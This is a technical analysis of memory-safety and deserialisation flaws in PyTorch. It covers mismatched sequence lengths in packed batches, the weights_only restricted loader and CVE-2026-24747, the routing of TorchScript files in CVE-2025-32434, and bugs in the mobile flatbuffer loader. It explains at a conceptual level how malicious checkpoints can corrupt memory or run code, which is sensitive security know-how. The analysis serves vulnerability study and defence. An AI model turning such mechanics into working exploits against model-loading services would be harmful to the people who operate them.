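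The same mistake before packing does less harm. If a program passes lengths of 3, 3 and 3 to `pack_padded_sequence` along with the padded tensor, all nine positions exist, and packing treats three padding zeros as data. The network's output may be wrong, but nothing reads outside the tensor.

In PyTorch 2.6.0, the Python code doesn't catch a mismatch between `data` and `batch_sizes`. The `PackedSequence` constructor checks only that `batch_sizes` is on the CPU. The documentation tells users never to create these objects manually, and a comment in the code gives internal use as the reason for leaving out another check. `pad_packed_sequence`, which turns a packed batch back into a padded one, checks that any total length the caller requests is long enough. It then passes `data` and `batch_sizes` to a native function, `_pad_packed_sequence`, without comparing them. That function is the last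 place to compare them before the copying starts. A check in the constructor wouldn't be enough, since a program can change the contents of either tensor afterwards.

Whether a mismatch corrupts memory depends on how the code copies the data. A forum thread, *Pad_packed_sequence cannot unpack*, shows an old Python version of the function that copied slices with ordinary tensor assignments, which raised an error when the sizes disagreed. Huawei (2025) wrote a C++ version that reshapes the data into steps by sequences, and a reshape fails unless the number of elements matches. This version expects the data to still include the filler, so it would also reject six rows with [3,2,1]. A loop over raw addresses does not check sizes this way. The [3,3,3] example therefore shows what native code has to guard against, but it does not necessarily cause an out-of-bounds read in every version of PyTorch.

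*ferrotorch-nn 0.6.2*, a third-party Rust imitation of PyTorch whose source is on Docs.rs, adds up `batch_sizes` and returns an error if the total differs from the number of rows. It would reject [3,3,3] for data with 6 rows, because the total is 9. The check takes one addition per step, which is little work compared with copying the rows, and it doesn't have to wait for a GPU because `batch_sizes` is always on the CPU.

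A list can have the correct total and still be invalid. The list [2,1,3] also adds up to 6, but packing could never produce it, because a sequence that has ended can't start again. A function that takes the number of sequences from the first entry would reserve space for two sequences of three steps. At the third step it would try to write three rows where there is room for two, and the last would fall outside the output. This list would pass the ferrotorch code's check on the total, but Rust's bounds checks on slices would stop the program before the write. C++ code has to check explicitly that the list isn't empty, that its entries are positive and never increase, and that they add up to the number of rows.

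### The two flaws reported in PyTorch 2.6.0

GitLab's *CVE-2025-2998* (2025) concerns `pad_packed_sequence`, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-2999* (2025) concerns `unpack_sequence`, which turns a packed batch into a list of separate tensors. Both describe memory corruption that requires local access, and both mention a public exploit. They label the flaws CWE-119, a broad category that covers reads and writes outside a buffer. Both link to PyTorch issue 149622 and to commit 4945180.

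The two CVEs have so much in common probably because they describe one fault in PyTorch's native padding code, which a caller can reach through either `pad_packed_sequence` or `unpack_sequence`. In the source, `unpack_sequence` calls `pad_packed_sequence` and then `unpad_sequence`, which removes the filler. The corruption is unlikely to occur in `unpad_sequence`, which numbers the positions in each padded row and keeps those whose number is less than the length. A length of a million would keep the whole row, because the code compares the length with positions that exist and never computes an address from it.

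None of the advisories identifies the faulty input or describes the check that the commit added. PyTorch 2.6.0 passes `data` and `batch_sizes` on without comparing them, so a mismatch between them is a plausible cause, but an empty or increasing `batch_sizes` would fit the description equally well.

The records also differ on which versions are safe. For `unpack_sequence`, GitLab lists 2.9.1 as the fixed version, as does CIRCL's *GHSA-VGRW-7CVW-PWGX* (2025), a copy of a GitHub advisory that GitHub reviewed in June 2026, over 14 months after publishing it. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-193* (2025) instead lists every version up to 2.6.0 as affected, and OSV's *CVE-2025-2999* (2025) lists only 2.6.0. For `pad_packed_sequence`, OSV's *PYSEC-2025-192* (2025) also lists affected versions up to 2.6.0, while GitLab links to the commit but states that no solution is available.

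The most likely explanation is that the reporter tested version 2.6.0 and some databases turned that into a boundary. Because the two functions share code, 2.9.1 is the safer minimum for both, although an earlier release may already contain the fix. Debian's *CVE-2025-2998* links to the commit in a contributor's (Nicoshev's) personal copy of the repository. GitHub can also display a commit from such a copy under the main project's address, so the link in the other advisories doesn't prove that PyTorch merged that exact commit.

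### Other operators that take lengths or states

`ctc_loss` has more lengths to keep consistent. Developers use it to train speech recognisers, which produce a set of character probabilities for each short slice of audio. The transcript has fewer characters than the audio has slices, and the slices aren't labelled with characters, so the operator adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments. For a batch, it takes the probabilities, the transcripts, and the length of each recording and each transcript.

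A program may join the transcripts end to end in one tensor. With transcripts of 4, 2 and 3 characters, the tensor has 9 elements and the third transcript starts at offset 4 + 2 = 6. One wrong length shifts the computed start of every later transcript, and the last one may run past the end of the tensor.

PyTorch's *Wextra fix for LossCTC.cpp (#66381)* repairs a check in the version of the operator that uses cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. The check requires one recording length for each item in the batch, so it would catch a missing length but not one that is too large. Before the fix, it compared a signed integer with an unsigned one, which can cause a negative number to be treated as a huge positive one.

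OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1970* (2026) describes CVE-2025-3730, a flaw in a different file that implements `ctc_loss`. The flaw causes a denial of service, with no reported effect on confidentiality or integrity, and is fixed in version 2.8.0. The entry doesn't identify the argument responsible, so it doesn't show that a wrong length caused an out-of-bounds access.

CVE-2025-3001 concerns `lstm_cell`, which takes state tensors with its data instead of lengths. The operator performs one step of an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network. For a batch of B sequences and a state of H numbers per sequence, the input must have B rows, and each of the two state tensors must be B by H. The weight matrix that multiplies the previous state must be 4H by H, because the network computes four sets of H values at every step. In the packed example, B falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as sequences end, so code that steps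 through the batch has to shrink the states at the same points. A kernel that took B from the input and used it to index a state with fewer rows would read past the end of that state.

### Redundant metadata

These cases all involve redundant metadata, meaning that a program holds two descriptions of one object and native code relies on them agreeing. The number of rows in `data` and the sum of `batch_sizes` both describe how much data there is. `sorted_indices` and `unsorted_indices` describe one reordering in opposite directions. A tensor's shape and strides imply a minimum storage size, which the storage's own size must meet. The sparse tensors in SparseTensorDenseAdd each contain two lists whose lengths must match.

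Keeping both descriptions is often reasonable, because recomputing `unsorted_indices` at every use would waste time and `batch_sizes` contains information that a row count lacks. But it is dangerous for code to reserve memory according to one description and loop according to the other. The *C++ API* documentation for Caffe2, which later became part of PyTorch, includes a packing loop in which the lengths determine where each copy reads and writes. Another operator, in Caffe2's sequence code, adds up the lengths in a loop whose comment describes a consistency check on the total.

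The best fix is to have only one source for each sequence's length. `pack_sequence` takes a list of separate tensors and measures their lengths itself, so its caller can't supply a wrong one. `pack_padded_sequence` can't do this because a zero at the end of a padded row might be filler or real data, so it has to get the lengths from its caller and check them.

PyTorch checks some of this when packing. Users on its forum have run into errors for lengths of zero (*Handling missing data when working with sequences with RNNs*) and for lengths in a tensor of the wrong form (*'lengths' argument should be a 1D CPU int64 tensor, but got 0D*). The order of the checks also matters. PyTorch's *Move empty check to the start of _pack_padded_sequence (#94885)* moved a test for empty input to the start of the native function, presumably because the code had been using the input before checking it.

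### Who controls the lengths

Most programs receive text or audio from outsiders and compute the lengths themselves. If someone uploads a longer recording to a speech service, the length and the data change together and still agree. Outsiders have even less control over the packed form, because a single native call produces both `data` and `batch_sizes`. The recurrent network then changes the values in the rows but not the number of rows. A mismatch would normally occur only if the program's own code altered one of the fields, for example by dropping rows from `data` without updating `batch_sizes`.

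An outsider has more control if the program accepts lengths as separate input. A service might let clients pad their own batches and send a tensor with a list of lengths, or a training program might read prepared features from a downloaded dataset that stores the lengths in another column. In both designs the lengths cross a trust boundary, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted program, so the program should check them against the data it received.

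An ordinary bug could also give an outsider indirect control over the lengths. Speech models often shorten a recording with a convolution before the recurrent network, so the program has to calculate new lengths. With a filter of size 2, a stride of 2 and no padding, 100 and 101 slices both become 50, because the convolution drops the last slice of the longer recording. A program that halves the length and rounds up would get 51 for the 101-slice recording. If that recording were the longest in its batch, its stated length would exceed the data by one row. Anyone able to upload audio could cause this by choosing an odd number of slices, but they couldn't control the size of the error or the memory beyond the tensor.

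Someone who supplies the model has much more freedom than someone who supplies only its input, because a model saved as a program can construct its own `batch_sizes`.

Correct lengths can also cause problems. In *`unpack_sequence` without padding*, a forum user with little GPU memory had chosen packing to avoid padding, but found that `unpack_sequence` creates the padded tensor internally. In the earlier batch of 100 sequences, unpacking would expand 10,990 rows to a million. An outsider who can add one very long sequence to a shared batch might exhaust the server's memory this way, even when the lengths match the data. Limiting sequence length protects against this.

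## PyTorch checkpoints and the restricted loader

PyTorch programs save a model's weights, and sometimes other objects, to a checkpoint with `torch.save` and read it back with `torch.load`. By default, both functions use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Reading a pickle file is a form of deserialisation, which means rebuilding objects in memory from a file or message. Whoever publishes a checkpoint can choose every byte in it.

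### Pickle as a stack machine

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small stack machine, a program that keeps its working values in a pile and mostly adds or removes them at the top. Suppose a checkpoint contains a dictionary with one entry, the 3 by 4 float32 tensor from the earlier examples, under the name "weight". Apart from some bookkeeping, loading it takes eight steps:

1. `EMPTY_DICT` puts an empty dictionary on the stack.
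2. `BINUNICODE` adds the string "weight".
3. `GLOBAL` names a function, `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, and the loader puts that function on the stack.
4. Several instructions build a description of a storage with 12 float32 elements, and `BINPERSID` replaces the description with the storage itself.
5. Further instructions add the offset 0, the shape (3,4) and the strides (4,1), and gather them with the storage into a tuple, a fixed sequence of values.
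6. `REDUCE` calls the function with the tuple as its arguments and leaves the resulting tensor on the stack.
7. `SETITEM` takes the tensor and the string off the stack and stores the tensor in the dictionary under that name.
8. `STOP` ends the loading and returns the dictionary.

Ordinary pickle rebuilds objects by calling functions, whether or not they relate to tensors. `GLOBAL` can import any installed module and fetch a function from it, and `REDUCE` calls whatever function is on the stack. A file can therefore make the loader delete files or start another program.

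mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's announcement of a safer default, called this "inherently unsafe". The announcement gave the example of an intern at ByteDance who attacked large training runs, partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints. Better bounds checks would not stop an attack of this kind, because it needs no memory error.

### What a .pth file contains

Since version 1.6.0, `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive, usually with the extension .pt or .pth. (TorchScript archives are also ZIP files but need a different loader.) PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists the contents:

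- `data.pkl`, the pickle instructions for everything except the storages;
- `data/`, a folder with one record for each storage, numbered from 0;
- `byteorder`, which gives the order of the bytes within each number on the machine that saved the file;
- `version`, a version number for the loader.

The archive keeps storages separate from tensors, as PyTorch does in memory, so that several tensors can share one storage. In the documentation's example, saving only a five-element view of a 999-element tensor still writes all 999 elements, because the view shares the larger tensor's storage.

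This layout stores the size of each storage twice. The instructions in `data.pkl` include the number of elements, and the ZIP archive records the length of each record in bytes. For the 3 by 4 tensor, these should be 12 elements and 48 bytes. The two sizes agree in any ordinary file that `torch.save` produces, but anyone can edit the file afterwards. By default, `torch.save` also stores a checksum for each record, which helps detect accidental damage. However, an attacker who changes a record can compute a new checksum, and `torch.load` also accepts files saved without checksums.

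### How the restricted loader works

The restricted loader is `torch.load` with the argument `weights_only=True`. PyTorch introduced it in *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* to address the risk of arbitrary code execution. It permitted basic Python types such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, along with a few PyTorch types for tensors and storages. At first, users had to turn it on.

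The restricted loader has its own version of the stack machine, which PyTorch's developers adapted from Python's. In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* applies these limits to the instructions that can do the most:

| Instruction | Ordinary purpose | Limit in the restricted loader |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Import a module and fetch a function or class | The full name must be in a dictionary of approved objects; the loader imports nothing |
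| `REDUCE` | Call a function | The function must be approved |
| `NEWOBJ` | Create an object of a given class | The class must be approved |
| `BUILD` | Set the internal state of an object | The object must be a tensor, a parameter, an `OrderedDict` or another approved type |
| `BINPERSID` | Load an object kept outside the pickle data | The object must be a storage |
| `APPEND`, `APPENDS` | Add items to a list | The object must be a list |
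| `SETITEM`, `SETITEMS` | Set entries in a dictionary | None |

Most of the remaining instructions build simple values or rearrange the stack. The loader stops with an error if it reaches an instruction it does not support.

The approved list includes a few general Python types, such as sets and byte arrays, along with PyTorch's element types, tensor classes and storage classes. It also includes twelve functions that rebuild particular kinds of tensor, including sparse tensors, quantised tensors (whose numbers have reduced precision) and nested tensors (which group tensors of different shapes). A separate function handles tensor subclasses. These functions are short and written in Python, but the objects they create depend on native code.

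One of the checks in version 2.6.0 has a bug. According to its error message, a storage's identifier must be a tuple or an integer, but a double negative in the condition makes the check reject integers and accept every other type. The bug is probably harmless, because PyTorch's loading code separately requires a tuple before it reads a storage.

Some checkpoints contain types not on the list, such as NumPy arrays or custom tensor classes. Users can approve more types and functions with `add_safe_globals`, which lasts for the rest of the process unless the program clears it, or with `safe_globals`, which covers one block of code. Loading a file can then call an approved function, or create objects of an approved class and set their state, using arguments from the file. The loader always blocks four modules that give access to the operating system or Python's internals (`os`, `posix`, `nt`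 and `sys`), even if the user approves something from them. The `subprocess` module, which starts other programs, is not one of the four, so the protection depends mostly on the user's judgement.

The function `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` lists the names in a file that still need approval, without running the file. According to PyTorch, the function can miss types that don't exist until loading begins, such as NumPy's element types.

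### The change of default in PyTorch 2.6

From version 2.6, `torch.load` uses the restricted loader unless the caller passes `weights_only=False` or supplies a different pickle module. PyTorch had warned of this change since version 2.4. Checkpoints that contain only ordinary tensors should load as before, but files containing a whole saved model, with its Python classes, now fail with an error.

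The error message suggests either running `torch.load` again with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed", or approving the missing types. It warns users to do either only if they trust the file. A user in a hurry may choose the first option despite the warning, which brings back all the dangers of ordinary pickle.

The PyTorch version alone does not show which loader a program uses. Older code may set `weights_only=False` explicitly, and the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` restores the old default for calls that do not set `weights_only`. Another variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, forces every call to use the restricted loader, even if the code sets `weights_only=False`.

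### CVE-2026-24747

In January 2026, GitHub published an advisory on CVE-2026-24747, a memory-corruption flaw in the restricted loader, and credited Ji'an Zhou with discovering it. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory even with `weights_only=True`, which might let an attacker run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

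The advisory describes two defects. The loader accepted `SETITEM` and `SETITEMS` on objects that were not dictionaries, and storages whose declared number of elements did not match the data in the archive.

#### Setting items on the wrong kind of object

In version 2.6.0, `SETITEM` pops a value and a key off the stack, then runs `object[key] = value` on whatever object is now at the top. The code assumes that this object is a dictionary. Python determines where a dictionary stores each entry, so a strange key cannot direct a write to a particular place in memory.

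However, Python uses the same square brackets for other types, and the object's type determines which code runs. If the object is a tensor, the key is an index and the value is data to write at that index. Native code must then safely turn the index into a memory address for every combination of target, index and value. Its arguments normally come from a programmer, who has no reason to attack their own process, but the missing check let whoever created the file supply them.

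According to OSV, this corrupted the heap, the memory from which a program allocates objects as it runs. The advisory does not identify the type of object responsible, so a tensor is only an example of how the assumption can fail.

The omission is visible in the 2.6.0 source, where a comment at the top of the file lists the loader's restrictions, including those on `BUILD` and `APPEND`, but has no entry for `SETITEM`. In Python's ordinary pickle code, a check on `SETITEM` would add almost no security, since a malicious file can call any function it likes. The check became important only when PyTorch's developers adapted that code for a loader meant to restrict what a file can do.

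The advisory attributes the flaw to a failure to validate instructions, which implies that version 2.10.0 checks the target of `SETITEM` much as earlier versions check the target of `APPEND`. The new check cannot require Python's basic `dict` type, though, because PyTorch models normally provide their weights in an `OrderedDict`. The approved list also contains `Counter`, a dictionary that counts items. Rejecting these types would break many legitimate checkpoints.

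#### A storage larger than its data

The second defect involves the two sizes in a .pth file. When the restricted loader reaches `BINPERSID`, Python code multiplies the declared element count by the element size and passes the resulting byte count to native code, which reads the record from the archive and creates a storage.

In PyTorch's native code before the fix, the function `getRecord` returns a block of memory and its true size. One caller, `get_record`, uses both, but another, `get_storage_from_record`, keeps the block and gives the new storage the size declared in `data.pkl` instead of the true size.

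Suppose `data.pkl` declares 12 float32 elements for the 3 by 4 tensor, but the record contains only 5. The block is then 20 bytes, while the storage's recorded size is 48 bytes. The tensor's furthest position is 11, which is less than 12, so its shape and strides look valid for a storage of that size. But element (1,1) begins at byte 20, the first byte outside the block. It and the six elements after it cover 28 bytes that may belong to another object. Printing the tensor would read those bytes, and updating the weights during training would overwrite them.

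Native code throughout PyTorch assumes that a storage has at least as much memory as its recorded size, and this function allowed a file to break that assumption. A kernel can check every index against the tensor's shape, and PyTorch can check the shape against the storage's recorded size, but neither check detects a recorded size that is larger than the actual memory.

A declared count that is too small only hides part of the data, so it does not have this effect. To protect memory, the loader has to reject a storage whose declared size exceeds the length of its record. Requiring the two to be equal would also catch some damaged files. Either check takes one comparison per storage, which is negligible work compared with reading the weights. The advisory attributes the defect to poor validation of "storage metadata", so version 2.10.0 presumably includes a similar check, but the advisory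 does not give its exact form.

With `mmap=True`, a recent copy of PyTorch's loading code maps the whole checkpoint file into memory and treats each storage as a slice of it. An inflated count would then probably expose neighbouring records from the same file instead of unrelated memory. For the older, non-ZIP format, PyTorch allocates the declared number of bytes before filling them, so the recorded size matches the allocated block from the start.

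#### How serious the flaw was

The flaw's CVSS score is 8.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker can deliver the file over a network and needs no privileges, but that a user has to load it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw on 30 January 2026 and found no known exploitation, no easy way to automate an attack, and total technical impact if an attack succeeds, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* calls the flaw a minor issue and lists the 2.6.0 package in the stable release as still vulnerable.

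None of these records describes a working attack from checkpoint to code execution. The high score is still reasonable, because whoever writes the file controls both the instructions and the data, and so has much more influence over what happens in memory than someone who can only trigger a crash. OSV classifies the flaw as deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502) and code injection (CWE-94). Neither is a memory-safety category, so a search for out-of-bounds writes by CWE number would miss it.

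### Why approved types are not enough

The simplest argument for the restricted loader, that a file limited to approved types must be safe to load, depends on several premises. The two defects showed that different premises were false.

1. *A file can name only approved functions and classes.* This holds by default, because `GLOBAL` looks names up in a dictionary and never imports anything. It becomes weaker each time a user approves another type without examining it.
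2. *A file cannot run other code indirectly.* `SETITEM` broke this premise. Tensors were on the approved list so that the loader could build them, but the missing check also gave files access to the code for changing an object's items.
3. *No approved function is harmful when it works as intended.* None of them is there to run commands or delete files. But some can allocate as much memory as the file requests, and PyTorch states that the restricted loader does not protect against denial of service.
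4. *Every approved operation is memory-safe, whatever arguments the file supplies.* The false element count broke this premise. The file could use only approved names and each function could receive the types it expected, yet the storage would still be larger than its memory.
5. *The program can safely use the objects that it gets back.* The loader cannot guarantee this, because it does not know what the program will do with them.

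If the first three premises hold, they show only that a checkpoint cannot run code the way ordinary pickle files can by design. Memory safety also requires the fourth premise, which a list of types cannot establish because it doesn't limit values, so an integer could be 12 or 12 billion. Establishing it requires examining the native code behind each approved operation and considering arguments that no legitimate file would contain.

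A check made when the loader creates an object may no longer hold when loading ends. Pickle can store an object in a numbered slot and fetch it again later, so a file can build one object from another and then change the original. Sparse tensors need special care because they contain a list of positions that native code uses to compute addresses. PyTorch validates rebuilt sparse tensors at the end of loading. For the older file format, it can't do so sooner because the positions arrive only after the pickle instructions have run.

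The approved list is still useful. It limits the loader to a short list that developers can review, instead of letting it call any function in any installed module, and it completely blocks the easiest attack unless users approve something dangerous. In the announcement, mikaylagawarecki promised only that the new default would "incrementally improve" safety. PyTorch added a description of the loader's limitations to its documentation in October 2025, three months before the advisory. The documentation now includes a warning that memory corruption during a restricted load "might still be possible".

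The same documentation gives an example of how the last premise can fail. A checkpoint may contain two ordinary tensors that the program later combines into a sparse tensor, using one as the positions and the other as the values. If the positions are out of range, native code may read or write outside the tensor's memory. The loader cannot catch this, since each tensor is valid on its own and the file need not show that they belong together. A program that loads `data` and `batch_sizes` from a checkpoint to build a packed sequence has the same problem. In both cases the program has to check the values itself before passing them to native code.

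## TorchScript and exported programs as model files

A checkpoint of weights doesn't contain the model's code. In PyTorch's documented usage, a program defines the network as a Python class, creates an instance, and loads the saved weights into it with `load_state_dict`, so anyone who wants to use the weights also needs the class. TorchScript, PyTorch's format and engine for saving a model as a program, stores the computation in the file with the weights. According to PyTorch's *TorchScript*, a process such as a standalone C++ application can load the file without Python installed.

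### A saved program and its interpreter

Suppose a layer takes the 3 by 4 tensor from the earlier examples, multiplies it by a 4 by 2 matrix of weights, adds a number to each column and replaces negative results with zero. A checkpoint of this layer holds ten numbers, with their names and shapes. A TorchScript file also holds the instructions to multiply, add and replace negatives.

Developers can produce the instructions in two ways. `torch.jit.trace` runs a function on an example input and records the operators it calls, while `torch.jit.script` compiles the function's source code. The results differ if the function branches on the values in its input. For example, a function might double its input when the sum is positive and otherwise return it unchanged. Tracing it with an input whose sum is positive records only the doubling, while scripting it keeps the test and both branches.

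A saved TorchScript file is a ZIP archive with pickled data and storages, much like a checkpoint, but it also has a folder of source text in a restricted form of Python. When a program calls `torch.jit.load`, PyTorch compiles this text into instructions for an interpreter written in C++. The interpreter is a stack machine, like pickle's, but it can also branch, loop and call other functions in the file. A TorchScript class may define a method that restores its state during loading, so some of this code can run before the model receives any input.

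A TorchScript file can't import Python modules, so it can do less than an ordinary pickle file. It can call only the operators that PyTorch has registered with the engine, but there are many of these, and most are native code. Whoever writes the file chooses the operators, their order and their arguments.

### CVE-2025-32434: the wrong loader

`torch.load` is meant for checkpoints, but people often pass it TorchScript files by mistake. Both kinds of file commonly have the extension .pt. Before version 2.6.0, the function checked each ZIP archive for a record that TorchScript always writes. If it found one, it printed a warning and passed the file to `torch.jit.load`, even when the caller had set `weights_only=True`.

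The restricted loader therefore never read the file, so its list of approved types had no effect. Whoever made the file could choose which loader read it. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the problem. GitHub published an advisory in April 2025, which appears in OSV's *PyTorch: `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` leads to remote code execution* (2025). In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference that August, Zhou and Song (2025) said that the safety of `weights_only=True` had gone unchallenged for years.

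Access to the TorchScript engine is more dangerous because its operators can do more than arithmetic. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of the researchers' talk at Black Hat USA, counts more than 2,000 built-in operators. The researchers found one that could write files anywhere the process had permission, and another that could read them. Being able to write any file often leads to code execution, since other programs run files that they find in known places. The researchers confirmed that they could run code through vLLM, a server for language models, and Hugging Face Transformers, a popular model library.

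In CVE-2025-32434, `torch.load` sent the file to the wrong loader. The flaw lies in that routing and in what the loader's operators can do when working as their developers intended, and it involves no memory error. The advisory therefore classifies it as deserialisation of untrusted data.

The same research also found a heap overflow in the TorchScript path, according to Conference Intel, which gives no cause, CVE number or affected version. The DEF CON abstract mentions only "several vulnerabilities". The file-access attack doesn't depend on the overflow, so fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

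GitHub rated CVE-2025-32434 critical, assuming that an attack works over a network and needs no user action. The second assumption is debatable, because CVE-2026-24747, a later flaw in the restricted loader, also requires someone to load a file and was scored as requiring user interaction. OSV lists every release from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected, but `weights_only` first appeared in 1.13, so earlier releases had no protection to bypass. Users who had never turned the option on were already exposed to attacks through ordinary pickle, so the flaw harmed those who had followed PyTorch's safety advice by turning it on.

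The fix in PyTorch 2.6.0 makes `torch.load` raise an error when it recognises a TorchScript archive and `weights_only` is true, instead of passing the file on. The same release made `weights_only=True` the default, so calling `torch.load` on a TorchScript archive without setting `weights_only` now raises the error too.

This closed the route but didn't change what the engine can do. A program that calls `torch.jit.load` directly, or sets `weights_only=False`, can still run whatever code the file contains, so upgrading to 2.6.0 doesn't make TorchScript files from untrusted sources safe to load. Some projects stayed exposed after the fix because they required a specific older version of PyTorch.

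### Memory errors in the engine

Three CVEs from 2024 concern memory errors in native code for running or loading TorchScript, all in versions before 2.2.0:

- CVE-2024-31580, a heap overflow in code for operators that take a variable number of arguments;
- CVE-2024-31583, a use-after-free in the mobile interpreter, a smaller version of the engine for phones;
- CVE-2024-31584, an out-of-bounds read in the mobile engine's loader for flatbuffer files.

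Operators with a variable number of arguments are risky in a stack machine. The program gives a count, and the operator takes that many values from the stack. If the count is five and the stack holds three values, an operator that doesn't check the count against the stack size will read before the start of the stack. In an ordinary TorchScript file, the compiler computes the count, so it should be right. But mobile files store instructions that are already compiled, and a damaged or malicious file can contain a count that the compiler would never produce.

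Flatbuffers, the format of some mobile model files, has a similar weakness. A program can read a flatbuffer without first converting it into separate objects, by following offsets from one part of the file to another. If a 1,000-byte file contains an offset of 5,000, following it leads outside the file's memory. According to *Segmentation fault in flatbuffers when parsing malformed modules*, the description of an earlier PyTorch fix, the format omits bounds checks at runtime for speed. Malformed files could crash PyTorch through its C++ and Python functions, including `torch.jit.load`. The fix verifies the buffer's integrity before parsing it.

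Such verification checks the structure of the file but not the meaning of every number in it. For example, a field may lie within the buffer but hold the index 40 for a list of ten constants, so the loader has to check the index against the length of the list.

Two further CVEs, from 2025, have less to do with hostile files than their descriptions suggest. CVE-2025-3121 concerns `jit_module_from_flatbuffer`, which loads a flatbuffer model. *pytorch pytorch (in torch.jit.jit_module_from_flatbuffer) torch 2.6.0 Memory Leak* (Default436352, 2025) describes a segmentation fault from running a small network of standard layers after saving and reloading it. The input had a suitable shape, and nobody had tampered with the file. Any developer might hit this bug, and the report doesn't show what an attacker could do with it using a malicious file.

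Sources also label this crash inconsistently. The report's title calls it a memory leak, but its text describes a segmentation fault. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-196* (2025) calls it memory corruption, but its score of 5.5 includes no effect on confidentiality or integrity. The crash may have come only from a null address. Debian's *CVE-2025-3121* lists no fixed version and classifies the flaw as minor.

CVE-2025-3000 concerns `torch.jit.script`, the function that compiles Python source. No public record explains the cause. OSV's *PyTorch is vulnerable to memory corruption through its torch.jit.script function* (2025), which includes the result of a June 2026 GitHub review, lists every release from 1.0.0 to 2.12.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. Debian's *CVE-2025-3000* also marks Debian's 2.12.0 package as vulnerable. It seems unlikely that anyone tested all those releases, so the range probably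 means reviewers knew of no fix.

Both OSV records for CVE-2025-3000 describe it as "critical", but their scores are low. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-194* (2025) gives 4.8 under CVSS 4.0, and the GitHub-reviewed record gives 1.9. The scores differ only because the GitHub-reviewed record counts the public exploit as a proof of concept, while *PYSEC-2025-194* leaves that field unset, which CVSS treats as the worst case.

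A low score is reasonable, as it was for `caching_allocator_delete`, because the input to `torch.jit.script` is normally a Python function or class inside the running program. The flaw would be more serious in a service that compiles code from outsiders but tries to stop them from running Python directly. Loading a saved TorchScript file skips this function, so the flaw doesn't affect it.

### One flaw or several in 2026?

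Two public accounts in 2026 described memory errors that could occur even with `weights_only=True`. In April, *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026), an article from the security company Cato Networks, described a .pt file whose metadata declares a large tensor but whose data record is tiny.

This matches the second defect in CVE-2026-24747. Positive Technologies' *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747* also lists "storage size mismatches" among the causes. Cherny discovered the problem on 22 December 2025 and reported it the next day, weeks before GitHub published the CVE and credited Zhou. The two researchers most likely found the same defect independently.

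Some doubt remains because Cherny names neither a CVE nor an affected version, and says that the vendor closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026. That is a strange reason to close a report of a flaw that PyTorch was repairing at about the same time. Separate teams may have handled the two reports, or Cherny's file may have differed in a way the article omits.

If it is the same defect, it was fixed in version 2.10.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*. Cherny's warning that people who follow every best practice "remain vulnerable" would then no longer apply to anyone who had upgraded. The article's claim of full system compromise also goes further than its evidence, because it explains the overflow but doesn't show how an attacker could use it to run code. Positive Technologies calls CVE-2026-24747 "fully weaponized" without describing an attack either.

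Cherny's article also covers a flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo framework, CVE-2025-33236, that can be exploited without a memory error. NeMo's importers always set an option that allows Python code from a downloaded model repository to run.

The other account, Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, covers a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026. It reports that TorchScript files could reach a memory-safety flaw when `weights_only=True` was set. The researchers used the flaw in a three-stage attack on a live deployment of OpenSearch, a search engine that can run machine-learning models. The newsletter doesn't identify the flaw, its cause or the version of PyTorch.

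Since PyTorch 2.6.0, `torch.load` should reject a TorchScript file under that setting. The attack may have used an older release, or the researchers may have bypassed the check. OpenSearch is written mainly in Java and accepts TorchScript models, so it may instead have loaded the file with PyTorch's C++ loader. That loader has no `weights_only` option, so the Python setting would offer no protection in any version.

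| Finding | File | Error | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | TorchScript, passed to `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` | Wrong loader; operators can access files | Before 2.6.0 |
| Heap overflow at Black Hat USA 2025 | TorchScript, by the same path | Heap overflow, cause unknown | Unknown |
| CVE-2026-24747 | Checkpoint, read by the restricted loader | Items set on the wrong type of object; storage larger than its data | Before 2.10.0 |
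| Cherny's finding | .pt file, with `weights_only=True` | Storage larger than its data | Not stated; before 2.10.0 if it is CVE-2026-24747 |
| Black Hat Asia 2026 | TorchScript, reportedly with `weights_only=True` | Memory-safety flaw, cause unknown | Unknown |

The table contains at least two problems, because CVE-2026-24747 is a memory error and CVE-2025-32434 isn't. Cherny's finding probably belongs with CVE-2026-24747. The Black Hat Asia attack may have used the heap overflow from the year before, since both involve TorchScript. It could also have used a size mismatch, because TorchScript archives keep their storages in separate records too. An administrator can't conclude from this that 2.10.0 fixes the flaw presented in the Black Hat Asia talk.

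### Exported programs and the .pt2 format

PyTorch's developers have been moving away from TorchScript. In the PyTorch developer forum thread *What's the difference between torch.export / torchserve / executorch / aotinductor?*, a participant promised that they would not deprecate it without a technically superior replacement. At that point, PyTorch still lacked a general runtime that could execute an exported model on different kinds of machine. By July 2025, PyTorch's documentation listed TorchScript as deprecated and directed users to `torch.export` instead, as does the documentation for version 2.10.

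TorchScript is deprecated, but its code remains in PyTorch. The records for CVE-2025-3000 list PyTorch 2.12.0 as affected, so PyTorch was still shipping the TorchScript compiler well after the deprecation warning. Old model files also last for years, and a server that has to read them needs the old loader.

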